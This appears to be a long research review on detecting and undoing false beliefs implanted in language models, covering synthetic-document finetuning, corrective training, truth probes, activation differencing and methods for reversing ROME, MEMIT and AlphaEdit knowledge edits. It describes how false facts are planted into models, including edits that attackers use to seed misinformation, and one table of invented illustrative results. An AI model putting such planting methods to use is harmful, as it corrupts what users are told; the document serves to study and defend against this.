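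A test set for the corrected cake model should therefore include questions that have the same answer whether the model believes cakes bake at 350°F or 450°F. One example is whether an oven that never gets above 150°F is suitable for baking a cake. The answer is no either way, so a wrong answer would suggest damage to the model's ability to use what it knows about ovens. If the oven instead reaches 400°F at most, the answer depends on which temperature the model believes. Researchers should report results for the two kinds of question separately and compare both with the clean twin's results.

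An indirect test can also miss a false belief if the model can answer correctly without using that belief. Tian and Rizoiu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B models implanted with false capitals, before any correction, by asking which currency is used in a country's capital or which continent the capital is on. One model had learned that the capital of Chile is Berlin. When asked only for the currency, it answered "Chilean peso". When told to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 questions, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they answered directly.

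A model can answer the currency question from what it knows about Chile, without using the capital. Only four prompts met the researchers' strict requirements for showing that the model had the knowledge for both steps, so the experiment shows that the false capital can affect an answer but not how often it does. For a corrected model, writing the true fact first should have the opposite effect. If the cake model states 350°F before it writes a baking schedule, the schedule can draw on that text. Testers should try the task with and without stating the temperature first, because users won't always ask for it.

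### When the true statements stayed in the training text

The replacement study's collapse did not recur when Tian and Rizoiu kept 465 true statements about each country in the implantation text beside 1,000 false ones. Correction lowered the implanted models' average accuracy in the game only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

The contrasts ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 percentage points, where a positive contrast means that correction went better for the implanted model than for the clean one. The large positive contrasts may reflect damage to the clean models, because three of the six that had further training finished below 80% in the game and a fourth finished at exactly 80%. The experiment gives little reason to think that an implanted false belief makes correction harmful, but its results are too unstable to rule that out.

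However, the corrected implanted models showed some signs of a surviving false association. They chose the wrong card on 143 of 825 boards, and 31 of those errors (22%) were the false capital, compared with the 14% that random mistakes would produce. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the implanted models chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the clean models on 72. The false association was evidently still easier for the implanted models to use than for the clean ones, even though the implanted models played fairly well when asked for the truth.

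When the true statements had been missing, the models almost stopped choosing the false capital but could hardly play, whereas models from the experiment that kept those statements could still play but were still slightly biased toward the false capital. The true statements may have protected the models' ability to use a fact. But the experiments also differed in how they assigned the false capitals, which countries they used and what the replay text contained, so Tian and Rizoiu don't attribute the difference to the true statements alone. They propose varying these conditions one at a time.

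SDF resembles the replacement study in that its documents never state the truth about the claim. But a false oven temperature is less disruptive than 11 swapped capitals, so it is hard to say which of the two results a corrected cake model would match.

### Supplying the fact in the prompt

Tian and Rizoiu ran a small pilot that suggests a way to distinguish between the explanations. They had one corrected implanted model, from the experiment that kept the true statements, play 55 boards. It got 43 right, compared with all 55 when the prompt included the true capital and 44 when it included an irrelevant fact.

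This model could answer the questions once the fact was available. Its errors probably came from failing to retrieve the capital reliably while answering. Supplying the true fact also helped clean models and implanted models that had not been corrected, so the effect was not specific to correction. The pilot had neither a corrected clean model nor replayed models for comparison. Supplying the fact did not help on a separate task that required a written label, where the score was 33 out of 77 whatever the prompt contained.

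The pilot did not test the collapsed models from the replacement study, where the test would be most useful. If stating the capital restored their play, their main problem would be accessing the fact. If they still scored near chance, correction would have damaged their ability to answer questions about groups of cities. Normal play on countries outside the false training would suggest that the damage was confined to the facts that had changed.

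### Clean models that also failed

Tian and Rizoiu tried to extend the replacement study to another model and another set of facts, but clean models used for comparison scored poorly in both tests. After they corrected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way, it regained its preference for the true capitals, but all three clean versions fell below 80% in the game after the same training. They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on US postal abbreviations. Direct accuracy again recovered to at least 96.4%, but one of the corrected clean models fell below 80%.

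A different decision task, which required Gemma-2-9B to write A or B, gave equally unclear results. The corrected model answered A on 169 of 192 prompts and was right on 119, compared with 137 right after training on fresh neutral text. Models trained only on true statements had similar problems, so the false capitals do not explain them.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether practice on other decisions would help. They gave one corrected Gemma model the true facts and 256 fictional examples of symbolic tasks, and gave another the facts alone. They then tested both models on a two-step task that went from a city to a zone and from the zone to a dispatch choice. A model passed a case only if it got the fact right in four wordings and the decision right in all four arrangements of the labels and options. The model that had practised passed 3 of 24 cases, and the model given only the facts passed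 7.

The original Gemma model made 94 of 96 decisions correctly, but only 32 after the first round of training on true statements, before any correction. Repetitive training on short texts seems to have made these models worse at following the task's format. When repeating the work on larger models, it would help to check the clean twin's decisions before implanting anything, and to use training text varied enough to keep them accurate.

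### What false posts about bushfires left behind

The bushfire study examines what happens to a story that contains several false details. Tian and Rizoiu trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the false Facebook posts, corrected versions of those posts, or neutral text. No copy learned the false version first and the true version afterward. The results show which parts of a false story a correction should target, but not whether later training would remove them.

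AAP's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* explains that the 183 people in the police figures had faced anything from cautions to criminal charges. The broader claim that arsonists caused most of the fires was also wrong. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) reports that a state inquiry found only 11 of 11,744 fires were lit with intent to start a bushfire.

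In the main condition, the posts made up less than 2% of the training tokens. Even so, claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on them, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. These claims were most common in response to prompts for a public briefing, appearing in 7 of 9 answers. The rate varied between runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

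To see how a false number affects decisions, the researchers asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number, 24, exceeds neither. As the models trained on false posts moved from answering 183 to other numbers, mostly 133, their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The change in answers made little practical difference because 133 also exceeds both 50 and 100.

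The false posts did not cause all of these errors. Models trained on neutral text also made more wrong decisions over time, rising from 55 to 68 of 96. The false-post models made 23 more wrong decisions than the neutral models at the earlier checkpoint and 18 more at the end, so this gap shrank slightly even though their total rose. Without the neutral models for comparison, the influence of the false posts would appear to have grown.

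Models trained on corrected posts did better but still made 48 of 96 decisions wrongly. In their written answers, they gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 cases, about as often as the false-post models did. One common wrong answer, 14, leads to the right decision at both thresholds, so the threshold test would pass a model that had the fact wrong. Similarly, a test that only checks whether a corrected cake model can tell if an oven is hot enough could pass a model that has the temperature wrong, so the written temperature should be scored too.

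Tian and Rizoiu compare the surviving arson story with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the gist of something longer than exact details such as a number. They also cite research in which human readers found false explanations of an event's cause especially hard to discard. Psychologists use the term continued influence effect when people keep reasoning from false information after it has been corrected. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, describe a well-known 1994 experiment in which people read that a warehouse fire had started near carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders. Some later read that there had been no such materials, but many of them still mentioned the materials when asked what could have caused the explosions. People can do this even when they remember the correction, much as a corrected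 model can state the true capital and still choose the wrong card.

*Black Summer arson* (2025) found, in two experiments with about 1,000 Australians and Canadians, that a misleading article blaming the bushfires on arson affected how people reasoned about fires, but that corrections removed much of its influence. A correction that also explained how climate change and other causes contribute to fires worked better than one that only rejected the arson claim. Language models may resemble people only superficially here, because people know when they are reading a correction, and nothing in corrective training marks the new text as one. Still, it would be inexpensive to test whether corrective documents work better when they state the true fact and also explain what the false story had seemed to explain, rather than only stating the true fact.

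## Looking for traces of the old belief behind a correct answer

A corrected model that gives the right direct answer may still carry some effect of the false training. The clearest evidence comes from the experiment where Tian and Rizoiu kept the true statements about capitals beside the false ones. After correction, the implanted models matched their clean twins on the direct test, but their median margins were only 4.5 to 5.1 nats per token, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for the clean twins. When told to use the false capital in the card game, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean twins.

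### The smaller margin

Per token, the corrected implanted models gave the true capital about 90 to 170 times the probability of the false one. For the clean models, the ratio was between about 400,000 and 20 million. The gap between the two groups is at least 7.8 nats, about twice the range of the clean runs, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain it, even with only three runs.

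So the false training had a lasting effect on the models' probabilities. That doesn't mean the false capital still influences what they do, because they will rarely give an answer that is 100 times less probable than the right one.

Ordinary training would also be expected to leave a gap like this, because its push on the answers' scores fades as the correction succeeds. In a simplified model with only two possible answers, whose scores gradient descent changes directly at rate η, the margin m grows as

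dm/dt = 2η / (1 + e^m)

Once m is large, e^m grows by a constant amount per step, so raising the margin from 0 to 13 would take about 3,000 times as long as raising it from 0 to 5. Tian and Rizoiu used AdamW, an optimizer that partly compensates for small gradients, so the real slowdown was probably smaller. But the clean models already had a large margin from pretraining, while the implanted models had to rebuild theirs with gradients that shrank as the margin grew. A small margin may only mean that correction stopped once the loss could fall little further.

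A small margin can also reflect a weaker true answer, a stronger false one, or both. Comparing the true capital with a city that neither origin learned would separate these effects. If the model favors Paris over Berlin by 5 nats but over Madrid by 14, the small margin is specific to the old false answer. If both margins are 5, the model is less sure of Paris in general. The published margins compare only the true and false capitals.

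### Readiness to use the falsehood

The clean models had never learned the false capitals, so the instruction to use them must have named the city. Random picking would have chosen that city on about 21 of the 165 boards. The clean models chose it on 72, which therefore mostly reflects how well a model can follow a false premise. The false training may explain the 53 extra boards.

Those extra boards may not be independent evidence. If the instruction pushes every model toward the false city by a similar amount, a model with a margin of 5 will choose that city more often than one with a margin of 13. The two measurements would then reflect the same weakness. The 125 boards also don't show that the models use the false capital unprompted, since the models chose it on only 31 of 825 ordinary boards.

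The result still matters in practice, because users often supply false premises. Someone might tell the corrected cake model that their grandmother's recipe says 450°F and ask for a baking schedule. The model might accept this temperature more readily than its clean twin would, even if both answer 350°F when asked directly. A test could include such a remark in the prompt, then repeat the prompt with 250°F to see whether the model is easier to mislead in general.

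### Truth probes

Researchers can also look for the old belief in a model's activations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reviews the research behind this approach. Marks and Tegmark found that language models represent truth as an approximately linear direction, and other researchers made models more truthful by shifting their activations along it.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses such a direction. It takes the activations a that a model computes while reading a statement, and estimates the probability that the statement is true:

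p = σ(w·a + b)

where σ is the logistic function, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on statements with known answers. Slocum and colleagues applied the method as follows.

1. They built 200 true and false examples from multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
2. They recorded the edited Llama model's activations at the last token of each, in layer 35, and fitted the probe to them.
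3. They checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.
4. They took questions about the implanted claim and attached each of two answers, one from the false world and one from the real one.
5. They counted the probe as inverted if it classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

For most false claims, with the main exception of the most egregious ones, SDF made the probe classify the claim as true and the corresponding true fact as false. The models' activations therefore changed for both. After a successful correction, the probe should classify both correctly again.

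Passing this test would be weak evidence, however, because a system prompt stating the false claim also inverted the probe in most cases, even though models with such prompts often abandoned the claim in debate. The probe evidently responds to something that a few sentences of context can change, which need not be a lasting belief.

A probe may also pick up the answer a model is about to give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), simple probes could predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer "True" or "False", even when the models were told to deceive. If the corrected cake model has only learned to say 350°F, a probe on a question about oven temperature might just repeat the result of the direct test. It seems safer to apply the probe to plain statements without asking the model to judge them.

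### Probes that search for a difference

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, adversarial probing, which looks for any linear direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into one Llama 3.1 8B model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the false events from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. For claims this plausible, finding no trace after correction would be little evidence that the belief is gone, because the probes also found none before correction.

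Where the probes did find a difference, it may not have reflected disbelief. The 20 implanted true facts should have stopped the probes from simply detecting synthetic text, but other clues remained. Slocum and colleagues broke one probe into interpretable components with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses activations as combinations of simpler features. Some components responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been responding to their tone.

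Corrective documents would probably not present 350°F as surprising. An adversarial probe could then separate 350°F from 450°F in a corrected model because these documents differed in style from the ones that implanted 450°F.

### Counting words for falsity

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a measure based on a Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a truth probe. The lens is a fitted linear map that converts a middle layer's activations into the form the final layer uses. The model's output step then turns them into a ranking of tokens. The measure is the number of English or Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B.

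The original model's score of 0.534 on false facts means about one such word in every two top-ten lists. In the SDF models, such words almost vanished for their own implanted facts, but the score also fell to 0.324 for facts implanted in other models. Some of the drop therefore seems to be a general loss of sensitivity to falsehood. A corrected cake model that scored 0.3 on "cakes bake at 450°F" might have lost the specific belief entirely. Comparing its score with the clean twin's would help show whether it had.

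A lens fitted on the original model could be inaccurate on a finetuned one, so *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also reports results with a separate lens for each trained model. The results did not change.

The readout agreed only partly with behaviour. The researchers told models twice that a claim was wrong and checked whether they still asserted it. The test covered 80 facts and included models trained to believe whatever fact a tag in the prompt contained. The original model still asserted the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained models in 47% to 55%, which matches the trained models' lower falsity readouts. But within one trained model, the correlation between a fact's readout and how often the model kept asserting it was 0.03. In a version with additional reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so facts that produced more falsity words were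 somewhat easier to dislodge. The readout is better for comparing models than for showing which facts a given model holds firmly.

### The surviving-belief margin

*Knowingly Wrong* offers the best evidence that an internal trace can matter for behaviour. The researchers finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts that it had originally represented correctly, one fact at a time. They then used a truth probe to calculate

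s = (mean score of true statements − mean score of implanted false statements) / d

where d is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. This is a margin between probe scores, not between the probabilities of two answers. A large positive s means that the model still represents the true fact as truer than the false one it was trained on.

Every finetuned model asserted its false fact, but s varied widely. Models with a higher s gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which the direct answers did not predict. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, with a false fact about Pluto as an outlier. When the training answers came from a coherent story in which the falsehood was true, most models had an s below zero, and misalignment was lower for 11 of the 12 facts.

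The researchers think the misalignment comes from stating something that the model represents as false. If so, a corrected model could also become misaligned by giving the true temperature, 350°F, while its activations still represent 450°F as the likelier answer. But the evidence is a correlation across 12 facts, from models that were trained on questions and answers rather than SDF documents and received no corrective training. Corrective documents that give a coherent account of baking might also leave less of a conflict, as the coherent stories did.

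### Traces of the subject

Activation differencing, the method that produced the word "culinary" from the SDF cake model, reveals the subject of a model's finetuning. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the researchers used 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions j:

δⱼ = mean(h_finetuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

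An AI agent that saw the words and sample texts produced from these differences, and could ask the models a few questions, identified the broad subject of the finetuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. The finetuning documents all share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the component of the finetuned models' activations along δ with the original model's, the finetuned models became worse at predicting their finetuning documents, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

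Mixing in web text weakens the trace. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents clearly weakened it, and with equal numbers the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. The implanted belief also weakened in the smallest Llama model, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A belief can therefore remain after most of its readable trace has gone. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already includes equal numbers of documents and web pages, so a model trained that way may show little trace even before correction.

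A clean twin would also carry a trace of baking, so it is more useful to compare the corrected cake model with its corrected twin. If the difference between them still translated into "frozen" or "450", that would be evidence of a trace left by the false documents.

### Damage to truth in general

Training on a false claim can also weaken a model's separation of true and false statements on other subjects. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a truth probe's average output was 0.88 higher for plainly true statements than for plainly false ones. After SDF on the cake claim, the gap was 0.78, and fitting a new probe to the finetuned model did not remove the effect. Training on two sets of neutral or truthful conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood is not the only possible cause.

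*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a related effect in 25 SDF models, each trained on one false fact. On average, they gave invented things such as the "Ondari River" a 34% chance of being real, compared with 0.8% for the original model. Their confidence in real things did not fall.

A low truth-probe score for 350°F after correction could therefore be part of a wider problem. Testers need to apply the same probe to statements unrelated to baking before they attribute the score to a surviving belief about cakes.

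### A live belief or a record of training

A trace may be harmless because a model can retain information about a claim without treating it as true. An ordinary model, for example, can repeat many popular myths from its training data on request. Activations can also carry information about when a model was trained on something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was finetuned in six stages, its average activations for the material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training. A cake model that learned 450°F first and 350°F later might carry the same kind of record, whichever temperature it now uses.

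The argument that the old belief is still active is based on signs that such traces can affect behaviour. Shifting activations along a truth direction can change how truthful a model is, and the surviving-belief margin predicted misaligned answers. The corrected capital models were also easier to lead back to the false answer than their clean counterparts.

What matters is whether the trace changes decisions, and an intervention could test this. Let δ now be the average difference between the corrected cake model and its corrected clean twin. For each prompt, researchers would replace the part of the cake model's activations along δ with the twin's:

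h′ = h_corrected + P(h_twin − h_corrected), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

If replacing the activation along the trace's direction corrects bakery budgets the model had been getting wrong, the trace was probably helping to cause the errors. If nothing changes, the trace might only be a record of the old belief, though the belief could also lie along some other direction. Replacing the same amount of activation along unrelated directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

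In the capital models, the false belief seems more likely to have been partly overwritten than to have survived intact but hidden. The models seldom chose the false capital unless told to, and the smaller margin could be explained by the loss gradient shrinking as they learned the correct answer. But no published measurements of their activations after correction are available to test this.

### The missing experiment

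The most useful next step would be to apply the same truth probe to four models: the original, the implanted model before correction, the implanted model after correction, and the clean twin after the same correction. A search of arXiv found no study that had done this.

Nutter and colleagues provide a suitable way to build the probe. They used 200 pairs of true and false statements on each of four subjects: Spanish–English translation, comparisons of numbers, general facts and cities. To check that a probe generalised, they trained it on three subjects and tested it on the fourth. They then froze the probe and applied it to several finetuned models. Freezing the probe keeps the comparison fair, but finetuning may shift the truth direction, so researchers should also fit a new probe to each model to see whether the conclusion changes. They should test several layers too, because the false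 answer emerged only near the last layers in some of Churina and colleagues' models.

The statements should include the truth, the implanted falsehood and a new falsehood that appeared in neither set of documents. These invented results use the formula for s from *Knowingly Wrong*.

| Model | 350°F against 450°F | 350°F against 250°F |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Implanted | −0.5 | 1.1 |
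| Implanted, then corrected | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Clean twin, then corrected | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Here the corrected model distinguishes 350°F from 250°F almost as well as its twin does, but it is clearly worse than its twin at distinguishing 350°F from 450°F, so the remaining effect is specific to the old false belief in 450°F. If both of its scores had been 1.0, the more likely problem would have been a weak representation of the true temperature, or damage to the model's representation of truth in general.

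The implanted model's score shows whether the probe can detect the belief at all. If that score had stayed at 2.4, as it might for an egregious claim, a score of 2.4 after correction would not be evidence that the belief had been removed. As in the behavioural tests, clean twins provide the baseline.

Connecting the probe with behaviour would take more than one claim. With a dozen or more, drawn from all four classes of plausibility, researchers could check whether the claims with the largest gaps between the corrected model and its twin also produce the most errors in indirect tests.

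## How correction compares with reversing a knowledge edit

Corrective training teaches a model the truth and relies on that to displace the falsehood. Researchers who study knowledge editing have tried to repair models more directly, by finding the weight change that made the model say something false and removing it. A knowledge edit is a small computed change to chosen weights that replaces one stored fact with another. Developers can use edits to update outdated facts, but attackers can use them to plant misinformation, and most work on reversing edits is meant to counter such attacks.

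### How an edit changes the weights

The standard example is ROME, a method from 2022. Each layer of a language model contains a small feed-forward network, and ROME treats the last matrix W in one of these networks as a lookup table. A vector k goes in, representing the subject that the model has just read. The vector Wk comes out and carries information about that subject to later layers. Making a model say that the capital of France is Berlin takes four steps:

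1. Choose a middle layer that earlier analysis showed to be important for recalling facts.
2. Record k while the model reads the last token of "France".
3. Search for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Berlin".
4. Add a correction to W so that k now produces v.

The correction is the product of a column a and a row bᵀ:

W′ = W + abᵀ, where a = (v − Wk) / (bᵀk)

Multiplying out gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. An input k′ with bᵀk′ = 0 produces the same output as before, so a good choice of b mostly confines the edit to inputs that resemble "France". The correction has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of bᵀ.

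Two later methods handle many facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and each layer's correction can have a rank as high as the number of facts. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT and multiplies the correction Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the inputs for knowledge that should stay the same. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the outputs for that knowledge do not change.

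Unlike a knowledge edit, SDF trains adapters that alter matrices throughout the model, and it fits them to tens of thousands of documents instead of one sentence. Editing the model's belief about the oven temperature for cakes would not change its beliefs about frozen butter and vinegar. When Slocum and colleagues tested both methods, edited beliefs held up much less well than SDF beliefs.

### Editing the fact back

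The obvious way to correct a false edit is to make a second edit that restores the true answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a true answer to a false one and then changing it back, which they call a round-edit. They used questions with several true answers, such as where a person studied, to see what happened to the true answers that neither edit mentioned.

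Their distortion measure compares the model's probabilities for the true answers before and after the round-edit, rescaled to sum to one. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, the distortion is

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

D is zero if nothing changed. Suppose a model assigns three universities probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 before the round-edit, and 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 after it. D is then about 0.15, using natural logarithms.

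The table shows the results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, when the false answer was unrelated to the true ones. MEND trains a second network to compute the edits.

| Method | Distortion | Other true answers that became less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.161 | 97.5% |
| MEND | 0.144 | 87.6% |
| ROME | 0.140 | 79.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.135 | 72.0% |
| MEMIT, teaching three true answers together | 0.027 | 3.8% |

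With the four methods that taught a single answer, edits succeeded on direct questions at least 99% of the time. Teaching three true answers together greatly reduced the distortion, partly because it directly protected two more of the measured answers, but its edits succeeded only 80% of the time.

Li and colleagues describe the distortion as potentially irreversible damage to the model's knowledge. Their design can't show that the false edit caused it, because it doesn't include a model that received only the second edit. Editing an untouched model to favor one university more strongly would also make the others less likely. Teaching several true answers worked, which suggests that much of the harm came from the content of the second edit.

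The same could happen in corrective training. A corpus that gives 350°F for every cake might make a model less likely to give 325°F for a pound cake, where that temperature is normal. Including the true exceptions in the corpus would be an easy precaution.

Reversing an edit may also require a second edit about the same subject, because an edit can apply very narrowly. In another of their experiments, one edit changes Marie's husband to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's wife to someone else. The second edit should make the first claim less likely. On GPT-J, it lowered the first claim's probability by 97% with fine-tuning, but by only 0.06% with ROME. Some of the drop with fine-tuning may come from general damage to the model, since fine-tuning also did the most harm to other true answers.

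### Removing the largest components

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to reverse edits without the original weights, any further training, or any information about what the edit said. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

W′ = σ₁x₁y₁ᵀ + σ₂x₂y₂ᵀ + σ₃x₃y₃ᵀ + …

The vectors x and y have length one, and the singular values σ give the sizes of the components, from largest to smallest. A ROME edit is also a rank-one component. If it is much larger than the components already in the matrix, it will almost equal the largest component of the edited matrix, σ₁x₁y₁ᵀ.

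In GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the directions of the edit and the largest component was 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). It was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the next few components also resembled the edit.

To reverse an edit, the researchers decomposed the edited matrix, deleted the n largest components, and added up the rest to form a new matrix. They made 310 ROME edits in each model, one at a time, and checked whether the next token after each reversal matched the original model's.

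| Model | Components deleted | Matches the original model | Still gives the edited answer | KL divergence from the original, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 → 1.61 |

Deleting components removed the false answer more reliably than it restored the old one. After reversal, Qwen still gave Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series. The reversed Llama models scored about as well as the edited ones on six standard language tests.

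A perfect reversal would restore any errors the original model made, whereas training on true documents could correct them. For example, the original Llama continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", although Tebow was a football player who only reached the team's minor-league system.

These figures use the best number of deletions for each model. Someone without the original model would have to guess that number. The exact number matters little for ROME edits in GPT2-XL, where deleting anything from 3 to 15 components worked at least 90% of the time. But for MEND edits in GPT-J, deleting one component restored 71% of the original answers, while deleting two restored only 11%.

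Edits that were more spread out were harder to remove. The best reversal rates for single MEMIT edits were 55% on Qwen and 75% on Mistral 7B, falling to 47% and 67% when 1,000 edits were made together. AlphaEdit reversals reached 81% on GPT2-XL and 64% on Llama, and 1,000 edits were about as easy to reverse as one. However, reversing a single AlphaEdit edit required deleting 475 of the 1,600 components in each edited GPT2-XL matrix and 2,162 of the 4,096 in each edited Llama matrix. The language tests covered only ROME edits with 15 components deleted, so they give little evidence of how much deleting half a matrix would harm the model's language ability.

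Youssef and colleagues could also identify the answer an edit had implanted. They trained other weights in the model to produce the edited answer from the edited matrix alone. On new edits of kinds seen in training, this gave the right answer for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, but fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. Someone planning corrective training could use such a method to list the falsehoods to correct.

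### Re-editing some facts and keeping others

Deleting the largest components removes every edit, including any useful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse chosen edits and leave the others in place. They assume that someone has already identified the facts to reverse but doesn't know the original answers.

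They first delete the largest 256 or 512 components, depending on the model, to make a rough reference model. This also removes the useful edits, so they use the reference model only to estimate what the original model would have said.

The simpler method re-edits the model, using AlphaEdit to push its next-token probabilities for the chosen facts toward those of the reference model. This is the closest counterpart to corrective training in this research, because it replaces the false answer with another and doesn't require locating the original edit. But its target is the reference model's output rather than stated true facts, so it will reproduce the reference model's mistakes.

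Their own method shrinks parts of the large components:

1. Decompose the edited matrix and take the same 256 or 512 components.
2. Give every entry of their x and y vectors a gate g, a trainable number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.9.
3. Multiply each entry by its gate, then rescale each vector to its original length.
4. Rebuild the matrix and train the gates to match the reference model on the chosen facts. A penalty discourages changes to how the model processes tokens other than the last one of the subject.

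Reversing half of the ROME edits in GPT2-XL left 74% of the other edits unchanged with the penalty, but only 23% without it.

The table shows the results of reversing 50 of 100 ROME edits. CounterFact and ZsRE are standard collections of facts for testing edits. "Reversed" is the percentage of the 50 chosen facts for which the next token matched the original model's, and "kept" is the percentage of the other 50 for which it still matched the edited model's.

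| Model and facts | Re-edit: reversed | Re-edit: kept | Gates: reversed | Gates: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 85 | 85 | 96 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B, CounterFact | 81 | 94 | 84 | 90 |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 76 | 91 | 76 | 84 |
| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 99 | 47 | 97 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B, ZsRE | 97 | 77 | 95 | 93 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 61 | 86 | 73 | 87 |

Re-editing kept more of the other edits than the gates did on CounterFact, but fewer on ZsRE. Each figure averages only two runs, so small differences mean little. When the researchers reversed just one fact, re-editing usually left more than 95% of the others unchanged, which is encouraging for corrections that target a single claim.

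The results were worse after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3. Re-editing reversed none of the 50 chosen facts in either collection. The gates reversed 30% of the chosen facts on CounterFact but kept only 28% of the other edits. Even the reference model matched the original on only 63% of the chosen facts, so the target itself was poor.

Jiang and colleagues trained the gates on paraphrases of the prompts used for editing, and the results above also come from tests on paraphrases. On the original prompts, the gates' success on CounterFact fell from 96% to 59% for GPT2-XL and from 76% to 46% for Llama. A corrected SDF model might likewise do worst on wording close to the false documents, so evaluators should include some prompts taken from those documents.

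### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

W_masked = W′ ⊙ K

The mask keeps each weight marked one and removes each weight marked zero. Removing a weight deletes its original value along with the edit, so the mask doesn't restore the original matrix.

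For ROME, a single mask was trained on 3,000 edits of ten kinds, with a different edited matrix swapped in for each fact. The training rewarded the mask for making the original answer more probable than the false one, penalised it for removing too many weights, and kept the model's output close to the original model's. This required the original answers and the original model's output, but only for the training edits.

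The masks also worked on new edits of the same ten kinds. The masks for ROME removed 10% to 15% of the weights in the edited matrix. The original answer then became more probable than the false one for 82% of new edits in GPT-2 XL, 79% in Llama 3.2 3B and 68% in Qwen2.5 7B. For MEMIT, where the researchers made 1,000 edits at once, the figures for the same three models were 74%, 78% and 70%.

Reversing an edit can repair some of the damage the edit did to a model or add to it. The researchers measured this damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama, a MEMIT edit raised it from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5.

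Holmov and colleagues argue that edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045. After editing with ROME, it gave the edited answers an average of 0.87. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so strongly that they fail to retrieve the old fact. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%, which supports the view that edits need the weights the mask removes.

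### Recovering the old answer with a prompt

Adding trained vectors to the input can also restore the original answer without changing the edited weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) placed 16 vectors before each question, which the model processes like tokens. They trained the vectors to restore the original answers on 1,000 edited facts, then tested them on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top answer matched the original model's for 80.07% of the new facts. The shared mask averaged about 73% in the same comparison.

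The learned vectors don't correspond to words, so a user can't type them. The researchers also searched for an ordinary text prompt, which recovered 49.0%. Finding either kind of prompt required access to the model's internals and the original answers, but anyone could then use the text prompt.

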